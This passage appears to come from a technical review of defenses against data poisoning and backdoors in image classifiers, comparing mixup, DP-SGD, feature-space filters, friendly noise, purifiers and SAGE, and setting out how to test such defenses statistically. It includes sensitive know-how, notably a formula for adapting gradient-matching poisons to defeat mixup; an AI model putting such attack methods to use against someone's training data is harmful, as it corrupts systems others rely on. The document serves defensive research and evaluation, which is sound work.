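With light DP-SGD noise (0.01), Borgnia and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 91.33%, nearly the same as with two-way mixup. Gradient matching still succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 45% against mixup. This 32-point gap has a standard error of about 12 points if the DP-SGD figures come from 80 training runs, which seems likely from their decimals. The gap against adaptive attackers was only 14 points, which could be due to chance.

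With heavier noise (0.05), DP-SGD cut the attack success rate to 1%, or 40% for an adaptive attacker, but accuracy fell to 81.62%. MaxUp did at least as well against the adaptive attacker and kept accuracy four points higher. In this setup, then, the augmentations offered a better trade-off between robustness and accuracy than DP-SGD at both noise levels.

*DP-InstaHide* makes mixup's advantage over DP-SGD look larger than it was. One of its tables lists attack success rates of 86.25% for DP-SGD and 5% for four-way mixup, but the first figure matches the earlier paper's result for an adaptive attack, and the second is for an unprepared attacker. When both defenses face the same attacker, the rates for DP-SGD and four-way mixup are 77% and 5% if the attacker is unprepared, and 86% and 55% if the attacker is adaptive. Four-way mixup still did better, but it lowered accuracy by about four points.

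### Filters

A filter looks for poisons in the features of a trained network, removes them (or sometimes relabels them), and trains again on the result. *DP-InstaHide* includes tests of three:

- Spectral signatures finds the direction in feature space along which images vary most and removes those that lie farthest along it.
- Activation clustering splits the features of each class into two groups and treats the smaller group as poisoned.
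- Deep k-NN compares each image's label with the most common label among its nearest neighbors in feature space, and flags the image if they differ.

The success rates below come from 20 trials each.

| Defense | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 95% | 90% |
| Spectral signatures | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Deep k-NN | Not reported | Not reported | 90% |
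| Activation clustering | 45% | 75% | 30% |

Spectral signatures and Deep k-NN had almost no effect. Activation clustering worked better, but mixup clearly beat it against feature collision, where only one attack in 20 succeeded with mixup. Against Convex Polytope, 14 attacks succeeded with mixup and 15 with activation clustering. The paper states that augmentation weakened this attack more than other defenses did, but for mixup that difference is a single trial. Gradient matching succeeded 30% of the time against activation clustering and 45% against two-way mixup, though the difference could easily be chance. The paper's table compares the filters only with four-way mixup.

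The better argument for mixup is that it preserves accuracy. In a backdoor experiment in the same paper, where a tenth of one class was poisoned, activation clustering lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 89.4%, while accuracy with mixup was 94.4%. Activation clustering splits every class into two clusters and discards the smaller one, so it always throws away many clean images.

### Why the same filters worked perfectly elsewhere

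In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result. Their victims trained only the last layer, and Bullseye Polytope succeeded every time without a defense. Spectral signatures and Deep k-NN each brought it down to 0%. Random noise left it at 90%. Adversarial poisoning, the researchers' own method of training against simulated poisons, left it at 10% at its setting $s=0.75$. (Raising $s$ makes this defense stronger and slower.)

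The kind of attack explains much of the difference. When the feature extractor is fixed, a polytope attacker has to move bird images toward a plane in exactly the feature space that the defender can inspect. Suppose a share $q$ of the bird images shifts by the same vector $v$. The spread of the class along that direction then grows by

$$q(1-q)\,\|v\|^2$$

With 500 poisons among 5,000 birds, $q$ is 0.1 and the added spread is $0.09\,\|v\|^2$. If the shift is large compared with the natural variation among birds, spectral signatures will pick out this direction. Deep k-NN should also flag a bird whose neighbors are mostly planes. Gradient matching doesn't need this shift toward the target, and when the model is trained from scratch, the poisons also help shape the features the defender uses to look for them.

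The defender's knowledge also mattered. Geiping and colleagues gave both filters the number of poisons, so the filters could remove about the right number of images. A real victim doesn't know that number, or even whether there are any poisons. *DP-InstaHide* used the settings from the filters' original papers.

The size of the training set may explain why spectral signatures did poorly against Convex Polytope, which also moves images in a fixed feature space. If the researchers used that attack's original setup, the filter had to estimate a direction in a 512-dimensional space from about 50 images per class, and it could easily have failed to distinguish five poisons from ordinary variation.

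Han and colleagues counted how many of 500 poisons each filter removed at a bound of 16/255, and the results support the explanation based on the kind of attack. Two further filters are EPIC, which drops images with unusual gradients during training, and Meta-Sift, which ranks images by how likely they are to be clean.

| Filter | Bullseye Polytope poisons removed | All images removed | Gradient-matching poisons removed | All images removed |
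|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 176 | 363 | 39 | 225 |
| Meta-Sift | 84 | 1,000 | 51 | 1,000 |
| EPIC | 481 | 9,237 | 60 | 20,174 |

Every filter found more of the Bullseye poisons. Against gradient matching, EPIC discarded 40% of the training set. Removing that many images at random would have caught about 200 poisons, more than three times as many as EPIC did.

### Noise and other defenses for training from scratch

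The most useful comparison for the from-scratch setting comes from Liu and colleagues, who introduced friendly noise. For each training image $x_i$, their program searches for a large change $\epsilon_i$ that hardly affects the network's output $f$:

$$\epsilon_i=\arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\zeta}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x_i+\epsilon)\,\|\,f(x_i)\big)-\lambda\|\epsilon\|_2$$

The first term measures how much the predicted probabilities change, the second rewards large changes to the image, and $\zeta$ is the limit on the change to each pixel value. The program computes the change once, after five epochs, and adds it to the image for the rest of training, along with fresh random noise at every step. The aim is to move the poisons off the sharp peaks in the loss that make them work, without hiding what the image shows.

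Liu and colleagues compared the combination with earlier defenses on 20 gradient-matching datasets, with a poison budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16/255. All victim networks trained for 80 epochs. The earlier defenses included EPIC and adversarial training, which uses images altered to raise the network's loss. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* introduced EPIC on the theory that only some poisons matter and that their gradients distinguish them. Adversarial poisoning, another defense, took much longer than the noise because it has to construct simulated poisons for every batch.

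| Defense | Poison success rate | Clean accuracy | Time (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 93.50% | Not reported |
| Friendly noise with random (Bernoulli) noise | 0% | 91.52% | 0:37 |
| Adversarial poisoning, $s=0.75$ | 0% | 91.29% | 4:30 |
| Adversarial poisoning, $s=0.5$ | 10% | 92.83% | 3:41 |
| EPIC | 0% | 90.04% | 0:48 |
| DP-SGD | 5% | 75.70% | 0:38 |
| Activation clustering | 45% | 87.69% | 1:01 |
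| Adversarial training | 60% | 92.03% | 2:37 |
| Deep k-NN | 75% | 93.72% | 2:55 |

With 20 trials, rates of 0%, 5% and 10% are indistinguishable, so the first five defenses have to be compared on accuracy and running time. Friendly noise combined with random noise does well by those measures. But plain uniform noise did just as well in the same paper, so the experiment shows no benefit from optimizing the noise when defending against this attack. Friendly noise is at least easy to reuse, since noise computed on LeNet, a much smaller network, also stopped every attack on ResNet-18, with 91.39% accuracy.

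This comparison omits mixup, and mixup's results from other experiments are not directly comparable. The undefended attack succeeded 90% of the time in the mixup experiments and 75% here, and the victims in the mixup experiments trained for only 40 epochs. Doubling the training might have improved mixup's accuracy more than an ordinary network's, and its effect on the poisons is unknown. The table therefore cannot show that friendly noise protects better than two-way mixup, or that four-way mixup reduces accuracy more than friendly noise does. Liu and colleagues argue that random noise smooths the loss far better than augmentation can because it changes every pixel independently, which is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

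They do report one comparison that includes mixup, for the Sleeper Agent backdoor. These rates are averages over 24 poisoned datasets.

| Defense | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.48% | 91.56% |
| Mixup | 69.75% | 91.32% |
| Spectral signatures | 37.17% | 89.94% |
| EPIC, milder setting | 23.93% | 89.56% |
| Friendly noise with random (Bernoulli) noise | 21.52% | 89.76% |
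| Activation clustering | 15.17% | 72.38% |
| DP-SGD | 13.14% | 70.00% |

Against this backdoor attack, mixup was a much weaker defense than friendly noise or EPIC, though it was about two points more accurate. The ranking may not carry over to targeted poisons, but this is the closest thing to a direct test of mixup against these two defenses.

Friendly noise also has a weakness in the transfer setting. It reduced Bullseye Polytope's success from 100% to 35%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 79%, probably because the fixed extractor cannot adapt to noisy images. The results of Geiping and colleagues suggest that a victim who trains only the last layer would do better with a good filter, although those filters were given the number of poisons.

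Mixing is among the fastest defenses because it requires no second network and no extra pass over the data. In a backdoor experiment by Geiping and colleagues, adding patches from other images during training, which amounts to CutMix, changed the training time by at most 1%. MaxUp is slower because it must evaluate several copies of every image.

The same researchers also compared CutMix and MaxUp with the filters and adversarial poisoning, but published the results as a graph. *DP-InstaHide* has a similar graph for adaptive gradient matching and concludes from it that augmentation gives the better balance of security and accuracy. Neither paper compares mixing with friendly noise or EPIC, both of which came later.

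### Purifying the images

Since 2024, researchers have tried to wash the poison out of the training images before the classifier sees them. Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, used two kinds of generative model. The first assigns each image an "energy", which is low for natural-looking images. A purifier then moves every training image $x$ downhill in small, noisy steps,

$$x\leftarrow x-\Delta\,\nabla_x\mathcal G(x)+\sqrt{2\Delta}\;\xi$$

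where $\mathcal G$ is the energy, $\Delta$ the step size and $\xi$ random noise. After about 150 steps, a poisoned image is closer to its clean original than to the poisoned version. The second kind, a diffusion model, partly covers the image in noise and then removes the noise, which takes about 75 steps.

Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, replaced these many steps with one. Their network describes an image as an 8-by-8 grid of entries from a list of 512 learned patterns, and redraws it from that description. The grid holds 576 bits of information, compared with 24,576 in the original pixels, so little room remains for a faint perturbation. (The paper calls the redrawn images nearly lossless, which is hard to believe at that size.) They report these results for CIFAR-10, with the success rate first and clean accuracy second:

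| Defense | Gradient matching | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44%, 94.84% | 46%, 89.84% |
| EPIC | 10%, 85.14% | 42%, 81.95% |
| Friendly noise | 0%, 91.15% | 8%, 87.82% |
| JPEG compression | 0%, 90.00% | 0%, 90.40% |
| *PureGen*, energy model | 1%, 92.98% | 0%, 87.52% |
| *PureGen*, diffusion model | 0%, 90.93% | 0%, 91.53% |
| *PUREVQ-GAN* | 0%, 92.80% | 0%, 91.43% |

The purifiers preserved accuracy rather well, but the table is unconvincing as evidence of protection because ordinary JPEG compression also stopped every attack. JPEG rounds off fine detail, and any camera or website may apply it. Even without a defense, the attacks succeeded less than half the time. Tests with such weak and fragile poisons can't show whether a defense is good or mediocre, and four-way mixup might well have reduced attack success to nearly zero too. Branch and colleagues didn't test a mixing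 baseline or an attacker who prepared for the purifier. They also propose purifying test images, which would alter the target itself.

Bhat and colleagues likewise chose EPIC, friendly noise and JPEG as their baseline defenses. They mention data augmentation only in their review of earlier work.

### Cleaning with a few verified poisons

The newest of these defenses, SAGE, starts from a handful of training images that an expert has checked. By default, Han and colleagues use 22: two clean images from each CIFAR-10 class and two confirmed poisons. A feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100 measures the similarity $s_{ij}$ between each unchecked image $i$ and each checked image $j$. The estimated probability that image $i$ is poisoned is

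$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where $g_j$ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, and $\tau$ controls how much the most similar images count. SAGE removes the image if $\hat g_i$ is at least one half. If an image were equally similar to all 20 clean examples, its similarity to the two poisons would have to be higher by $\ln(10)/\tau$. That is about 0.18 for $\tau=13$, one of the values in the paper.

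At a bound of 16/255, SAGE removed 480 of 500 gradient-matching poisons and about 417 clean images. The attack's success rate fell from 95% to 5%. Against Bullseye Polytope, SAGE found almost every poison and success fell from 100% to 0%. Training the extractor takes about half an hour, and checking a full training set then takes four minutes.

The main difficulty with SAGE is finding the two poisons it needs, because human inspectors rarely recognize them. Mixing doesn't require the victim to identify any poisons. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* doesn't either, and its defense, designed for the transfer setting, assumes that the victim has no images known to be clean. SAGE's developers also did not test it against adaptive attacks. They suggest that an attacker could make the poisons less alike, so that knowing two of them helps less in finding the rest.

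In their from-scratch comparison, Deep k-NN removed only 39 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%. In the other two papers that tested Deep k-NN against this attack at the same bound, it made no difference. In the from-scratch comparison, clean accuracy also fell from 94.86% to 90.07%, although the filter removed only 225 of the 50,000 images. Removing so few images cannot plausibly lower accuracy by five points. Accuracy fell by a similar amount with the other filters, so the defended networks may have trained differently from the undefended ones.

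If so, the change in training alone could have stopped many of the poisons from working, and part of the protection credited to SAGE and the other filters would be due to that change. SAGE's detection counts are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how the victim model was trained. Han and colleagues tested neither mixup nor CutMix.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* presents a statistical test that can reveal poisoning, and the test detected gradient matching on CIFAR-10. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) says that mixup and CutMix dilute backdoor triggers, but that most training-time defenses are largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy backdoor attacks. That is too pessimistic for gradient matching when the attacker hasn't prepared for the defense, since plain random noise stopped the attack.

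### Can a victim use mixing and a filter together?

A victim can filter the stored images and then train on the rest with mixup, and the two defenses should complement each other. If a filter removed 450 of 500 poisons, two-way mixup would produce about 100 examples containing some poison per epoch, instead of 995. Xu and colleagues' results with small budgets show that the remaining 50 poisons could still be dangerous for targets that clean networks classify unreliably.

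EPIC would be harder to combine with mixing because it uses the gradients of individual images to decide during training which ones to drop. The gradient of a mixed example depends on two or more images, so when it is unusual, the victim can't tell which image is the poison. The victim would have to do some extra computation to get separate gradients for the unmixed images.

*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) tested a combination of filtering and mixing against backdoors. A "victim" network learns from the poisoned data and helps to separate out suspicious images, and a "beneficiary" network then trains with augmentation. Mixup and CutMix both worked well against two attacks with simple triggers, mostly because the filter had already caught the poisons. The filter missed some poisons from two stealthier attacks, and neither augmentation suppressed those effectively. A variant that blends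 other images into the region the poisoned network focuses on did better.

That variant depends on the trigger occupying a particular region of the image. A gradient-matching perturbation can cover the whole image, so there may be no such region to blend away. None of these papers tests a filter together with mixup or CutMix against targeted clean-label poisons.

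## How should an augmentation defense be tested?

The choice of targets can largely determine the result of a poisoning experiment before any defense is applied. Xu and colleagues (revised September 2026) averaged 79% success over 900 gradient-matching attacks on planes, but many of the attacks always worked and others seldom did.

Huang and colleagues had seen similar variation with MetaPoison. They used poisoned frog images to attack 20 different plane images, with at least 12 victim networks for each, and success varied widely even though the two classes stayed the same. They concluded that the particular image matters more than the pair of classes. But in a larger experiment by Xu and colleagues, average success against planes still ranged from 57% to 74% depending on the poison class.

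### Predicting which targets are vulnerable

Xu and colleagues propose a measure of vulnerability that doesn't require running an attack. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of epochs, across many training runs on clean data, at which the network classifies the target correctly:

$$\mathrm{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\big]$$

Here $f_{m,n}$ is the network after epoch $n$ of run $m$, and $y_t$ is the target's true class. With 100 runs of 40 epochs, every CIFAR-10 test image gets 4,000 predictions. Clean networks misclassified one car image about five times in 4,000, and attacks on it succeeded 22% of the time. Clean networks classified another car image correctly only 110 times in 4,000, and attacks on that one succeeded 99% of the time.

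Xu and colleagues used EPA to pick the 50 most and 50 least reliably classified planes. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the most reliable group and 94% of the time on the least reliable. Ordinary misclassification may have inflated the second figure. When the researchers compared poison classes, they excluded targets that a clean model already assigned to the poison class, but they don't mention doing so here. Even if a quarter of the attacks on low-EPA planes had succeeded for that reason alone, the rest would have succeeded about 92% of the time, still well above 47%.

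A larger budget did not make up for a difficult target. On the ten CIFAR-10 images with the highest EPA, the attack success rate was 64% with a budget of 1%, and 73% with a budget of 5% (half of the poison class). On the ten images with the lowest EPA, the success rate was 70% with a budget of only 0.1%.

EPA can pick out some unusually difficult targets, but it can't rank the rest reliably. Across 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. (For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511, or 26% of the variation.) The large contrast comes from comparing the top and bottom 5% of planes. Results for VGG-13 suggest that success drops only near the top of the scale. Gradient matching succeeded 78–97% of the time on images with middling EPA, much closer to its rate for the lowest group than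 for the highest.

On TinyImageNet, EPA did not consistently predict vulnerability. Gradient matching worked best on the middle EPA group and worst on the images with the lowest EPA, where it succeeded 25% of the time for one poison class and 53% for another. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had too few training images per class, which would make their predictions erratic during training.

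The finished network's confidence can't replace EPA. In one comparison, average confidence in the true class was 99.85% for planes that were hard to poison and 99.99% for planes that were easy to poison. The researchers had restricted the easy group to images with confidence above 98%, so the comparison doesn't cover images the finished network is unsure about.

A second measure takes the poison class into account. The poisoning distance is the smallest single step, along the gradient that would mislabel the target, after which a clean network gives it the poison class:

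$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ f(x_t;\theta-\eta\,g_t)=y_p\}$$

Computing $\delta$ for all nine poison classes takes 1.3 seconds per network. For eight of the ten target classes, the average distance was shorter for the easiest poison class than for the hardest. But the gap was usually smaller than the spread between images, so $\delta$ is a weak predictor for any single attack.

*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports a related pattern in linear classifiers. An attacker who wants the classifier to misclassify a whole group of test points needs more poisons when the group is far from the decision boundary.

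### Hard targets or easy ones?

Xu and colleagues want evaluators to report an attack's success on the hardest targets. They argue that security is about the worst case, and that an attack that succeeds only on easy targets "does not reflect the real threat". This standard is reasonable when someone claims that an attack works on any image.

The worst case for a defense is the target on which the attack works best. Shafahi and colleagues expected a smart attacker to look for such targets. They attacked the 50 planes that their network classified correctly but with the least confidence, and succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 53% for random targets. If the second figure comes from 30 trials, like their other random-target results, the difference has a standard error of about 11 points and could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues' much larger experiment is stronger evidence for the same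 point. They acknowledge that their measures could help attackers find easy targets, but consider the added risk small because attackers could already find them by trying several attacks.

Some attackers have a fixed target. For example, someone who wants a scanner to pass their own suitcase has to attack that suitcase, however difficult it is. Others can choose the easiest target, such as someone who would be satisfied with any misclassified plane. A defense should work against both kinds of attacker, but averaging results over random targets can hide a failure against attackers who can choose.

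Suppose half of the targets are easy and half are hard, and that without mixup the attack succeeds on 100% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. If mixup lowers these rates to 90% and 0%, the average falls from 90% to 45%, the same drop that Borgnia and colleagues measured for two-way mixup. An attacker who chose only easy targets would still succeed 90% of the time.

A sound test should report results for randomly chosen targets and, separately, for the easiest and hardest ones. The experimenter should rank the images using ordinary clean networks and fix the groups before training any victim, because mixup could change which images are easy. The easy group should contain only images that clean networks usually classify correctly by the end of training, because an image they already misclassify, such as a car they get wrong 97% of the time, could make an attack appear to succeed even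 if the poisons had no effect.

### The comparisons that a test of mixup needs

Schwarzschild and colleagues use a fixed random seed to choose targets and training images, so every attack in their benchmark is tested on the same ones. An experimenter can do the same for defenses and also reuse the finished poisons. For each target, they would make one set of poisons and train one network on it with mixup and another without.

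| Victim's training | Training images | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, changed and mixup | Clean | How often the target gets the poison class by mistake |
| Ordinary | Ordinary poisons | The attack's strength without a defense |
| Mixup | The same poisons | Mixup's effect on an unprepared attacker |
| Changed in a harmless way | The same poisons | The effect of any unexpected change |
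| Mixup | Poisons prepared for mixup | Mixup's effect on an attacker who expects it |
| Changed in a harmless way | Poisons prepared for that change | Whether preparation fully restores the attack |

The clean-data control takes little computation, because a clean network doesn't depend on the target. The experimenter can train eight clean networks with each procedure and check every target on all of them. One network per procedure is not enough. Xu and colleagues must have used more than one, because they excluded 1,135 pairs of target and poison class. A single network gives each of their 1,000 targets only one class, so it could have excluded at most 1,000 pairs.

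In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping and colleagues expect most changes to the victim's training to defeat an attacker who hasn't prepared for them. The experimenter should measure this effect by changing something nobody would call a defense, such as the learning-rate schedule or batch size, while keeping clean accuracy about the same. If poison success falls to 45% with either mixup or a new learning-rate schedule, the result gives no reason to prefer mixup. These attacks react differently to different settings, so it would be better to test two or three such changes, chosen in advance.

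The most informative test compares attackers who have prepared for each change to training. If preparation fully restores the attack against a new learning-rate schedule but not against mixup, then mixup's protection doesn't come only from surprising the attacker.

**Matched accuracy.** The victim networks in the published mixup experiments trained for only 40 epochs, which probably put mixup at a disadvantage. All the networks should train for the same number of epochs, long enough for accuracy with mixup to level off, and the experimenter should tune the weight decay for each training procedure on clean data.

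If accuracy still differs, a single pair of numbers isn't enough to tell which defense is better. Geiping and colleagues therefore plot poison success against clean accuracy for several strengths of the same defense. For mixup, an experimenter could vary the share of mixed batches, then compare defenses at equal accuracy. It would also help to compare four-way mixup with an ordinary network whose training stopped at the same accuracy, about 87%, to see whether lower accuracy alone makes poisons fail.

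### Preparing the attack for mixup

A more thorough attacker than those in the published adaptive tests would also simulate mixing while optimizing the poisons. In gradient matching, this means replacing each poison's gradient with its average over the mixtures that the victim might form:

$$g_P=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\mathbb E_{\lambda,j}\Big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(\lambda(x_i+\Delta_i)+(1-\lambda)x_j,\ \lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j;\theta\big)\Big]$$

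The attacker can't compute this average exactly, but can estimate it at every optimization step from a few random partners $x_j$ and weights $\lambda$. Gradient matching already handles flips and crops this way. The attacker would need images to use as partners, which are easy to get when the victim uses a public dataset.

An experimenter should test the defense against ordinary poisons and against adaptive poisons made with and without simulated mixing, because simulating the defense weakened the attack in Geiping and colleagues' tests of their own method. The experimenter could also add random starts and substitute networks. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues describe the gain from using several such networks as modest but stable.

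If an experimenter tries several attacks and reports the highest success rate, noise in the measurements usually makes that rate an overestimate. The experimenter can avoid this by picking the strongest attack on one set of targets and measuring its success on new ones.

### How many targets?

Suppose that poisons succeed 45% of the time after a harmless change and 25% of the time with mixup. How many targets would an experimenter need to tell these rates apart? The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a significance level of 5%. If the two groups of trials are independent, each needs about

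$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With $p_1=0.45$ and $p_2=0.25$, the two terms in the numerator are 1.32 and 0.55. Their sum squared is 3.52, and dividing by $0.2^2$ gives 88 trials per group.

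| Success rates to tell apart | Trials per group |
|---|---|
| 90% and 45% | 16 |
| 90% and 73% | 81 |
| 45% and 25% | 88 |
| 45% and 35% | 376 |

The published experiments ran about 20 trials per defense, which was enough to detect a drop from 90% to 45%. An experiment of that size would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference between 45% and 25%. Comparing mixup with a harmless change requires a larger experiment than comparing it with no defense, because the gap is probably smaller.

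More comparisons also require more trials. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies Holm's correction to every comparison made, including those the experimenter doesn't highlight. With five comparisons, the smallest p-value has to fall below 1% instead of 5%, which would require about 131 trials per group instead of 88.

With 88 targets, the five poisoned rows of the comparison table require 440 victim networks. Xu and colleagues report that a from-scratch CIFAR-10 experiment took up to 100 minutes on one graphics processor. At that rate, 440 networks would take about a month on a single processor, or more with longer training. Their main experiment comprised 72,000 attack instances, so a research group could easily run a test of this size.

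### Using the same targets in both groups

The calculation above treats the two groups as unrelated, but the proposed test uses the same targets with and without mixup, so the experimenter can compare results target by target. This comparison depends only on the targets where the attack succeeded with mixup or without it, but not both.

Suppose the attack succeeds on 40 of 88 targets after a harmless change and on 22 with mixup. Many patterns could produce these totals, including the two in this table.

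| Result for a target | Number of targets, first pattern | Number of targets, second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds under both | 10 | 20 |
| Succeeds only after the harmless change | 30 | 20 |
| Succeeds only with mixup | 12 | 2 |
| Fails under both | 36 | 46 |

If the two procedures protected equally well, a target with different results would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. Let $b$ be the larger and $c$ the smaller of the two counts of such targets. McNemar's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven:

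$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{i}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

The paired test gives a p-value of 0.8% for the first pattern (30 against 12) and 0.01% for the second (20 against 2). An unpaired test gives the same p-value for both, slightly less than 1%. Pairing loses very little statistical power when targets differ little in vulnerability, and gains a lot when the same targets are vulnerable under both procedures.

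It can also reduce the number of targets needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a sample-size formula for comparing two language models on the same questions. With targets in place of questions and one network per target under each procedure, it becomes

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\Big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)-2r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}\Big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two results for a target. To tell 45% from 25%, an experimenter needs about 85 targets if $r=0$, 60 if $r=0.3$ and 43 if $r=0.5$. (The first figure differs slightly from 88 because this formula uses a simpler approximation.) Borgnia and colleagues did not publish results for individual targets, so the value of $r$ for mixup is unknown. It would be safer to plan for 88 targets and treat any benefit from pairing as extra precision.

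### Several networks per target

Testing more targets adds more information than training more networks on the same poisons, because success can vary widely between targets. In Xu and colleagues' results for planes with the hardest poison class, the average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual planes, each based on eight networks, had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points.

A single trial with a 57% chance of success has a variance of $0.57\times0.43=0.245$. Let $V$ be the part of this that comes from differences between planes and $W$ the part that comes from chance differences between networks. Averaging over eight networks divides only $W$ by eight, so

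$$V+W=0.245,\qquad V+\frac W8=0.42^2=0.176$$

The solution is $V\approx0.166$, about two thirds of the total. Eight networks for one plane therefore provide only as much information as $0.245/0.176$, or 1.4, independent trials. This exaggerates the problem somewhat, because Xu and colleagues chose planes from the two extremes of EPA. For their 900 attacks on planes not selected by EPA, the published percentages imply that eight networks provided as much information as about 1.2 to 2.5 independent trials.

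An experimenter who trained eight networks for each of 88 targets could therefore not treat the results as 704 independent trials. Miller found that this kind of error can make standard errors three times too small in reading-comprehension tests, where several questions share a passage. The remedy is to calculate one difference per target. If $d_i$ is the success rate without mixup minus the rate with mixup for target $i$, and $\bar d$ is the average over $n$ targets, the standard error of $\bar d$ is

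$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Experiments with many procedures and networks can use a mixed-effects model, a more general approach described in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026). It estimates the variation within and between groups of related results. If its standard errors differ from those of the simpler method, the results are probably more strongly related in some groups than in others.

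Whether mixup protects networks other than ResNet-18 is a separate question, which the experimenter can answer by testing other architectures. The experimenter should prepare the poisons on each victim's architecture. Otherwise the attack could fail because the networks differ, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the failure to mixup. When the victim keeps a pretrained feature extractor fixed, new random weights for the last layer change little, so the experimenter should vary the extractor instead.

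Training repeatedly on the same poisons is still worthwhile for a smaller set of targets, because it can show whether a 45% poison success rate with mixup comes from the same vulnerable targets every time. If every target had a 45% chance of being misclassified by each network, eight networks would all agree on only about 1% of targets. If mixup always protected some targets and never protected others, all eight would agree on every target. Even 20 targets with eight networks each would be enough to tell these cases apart.
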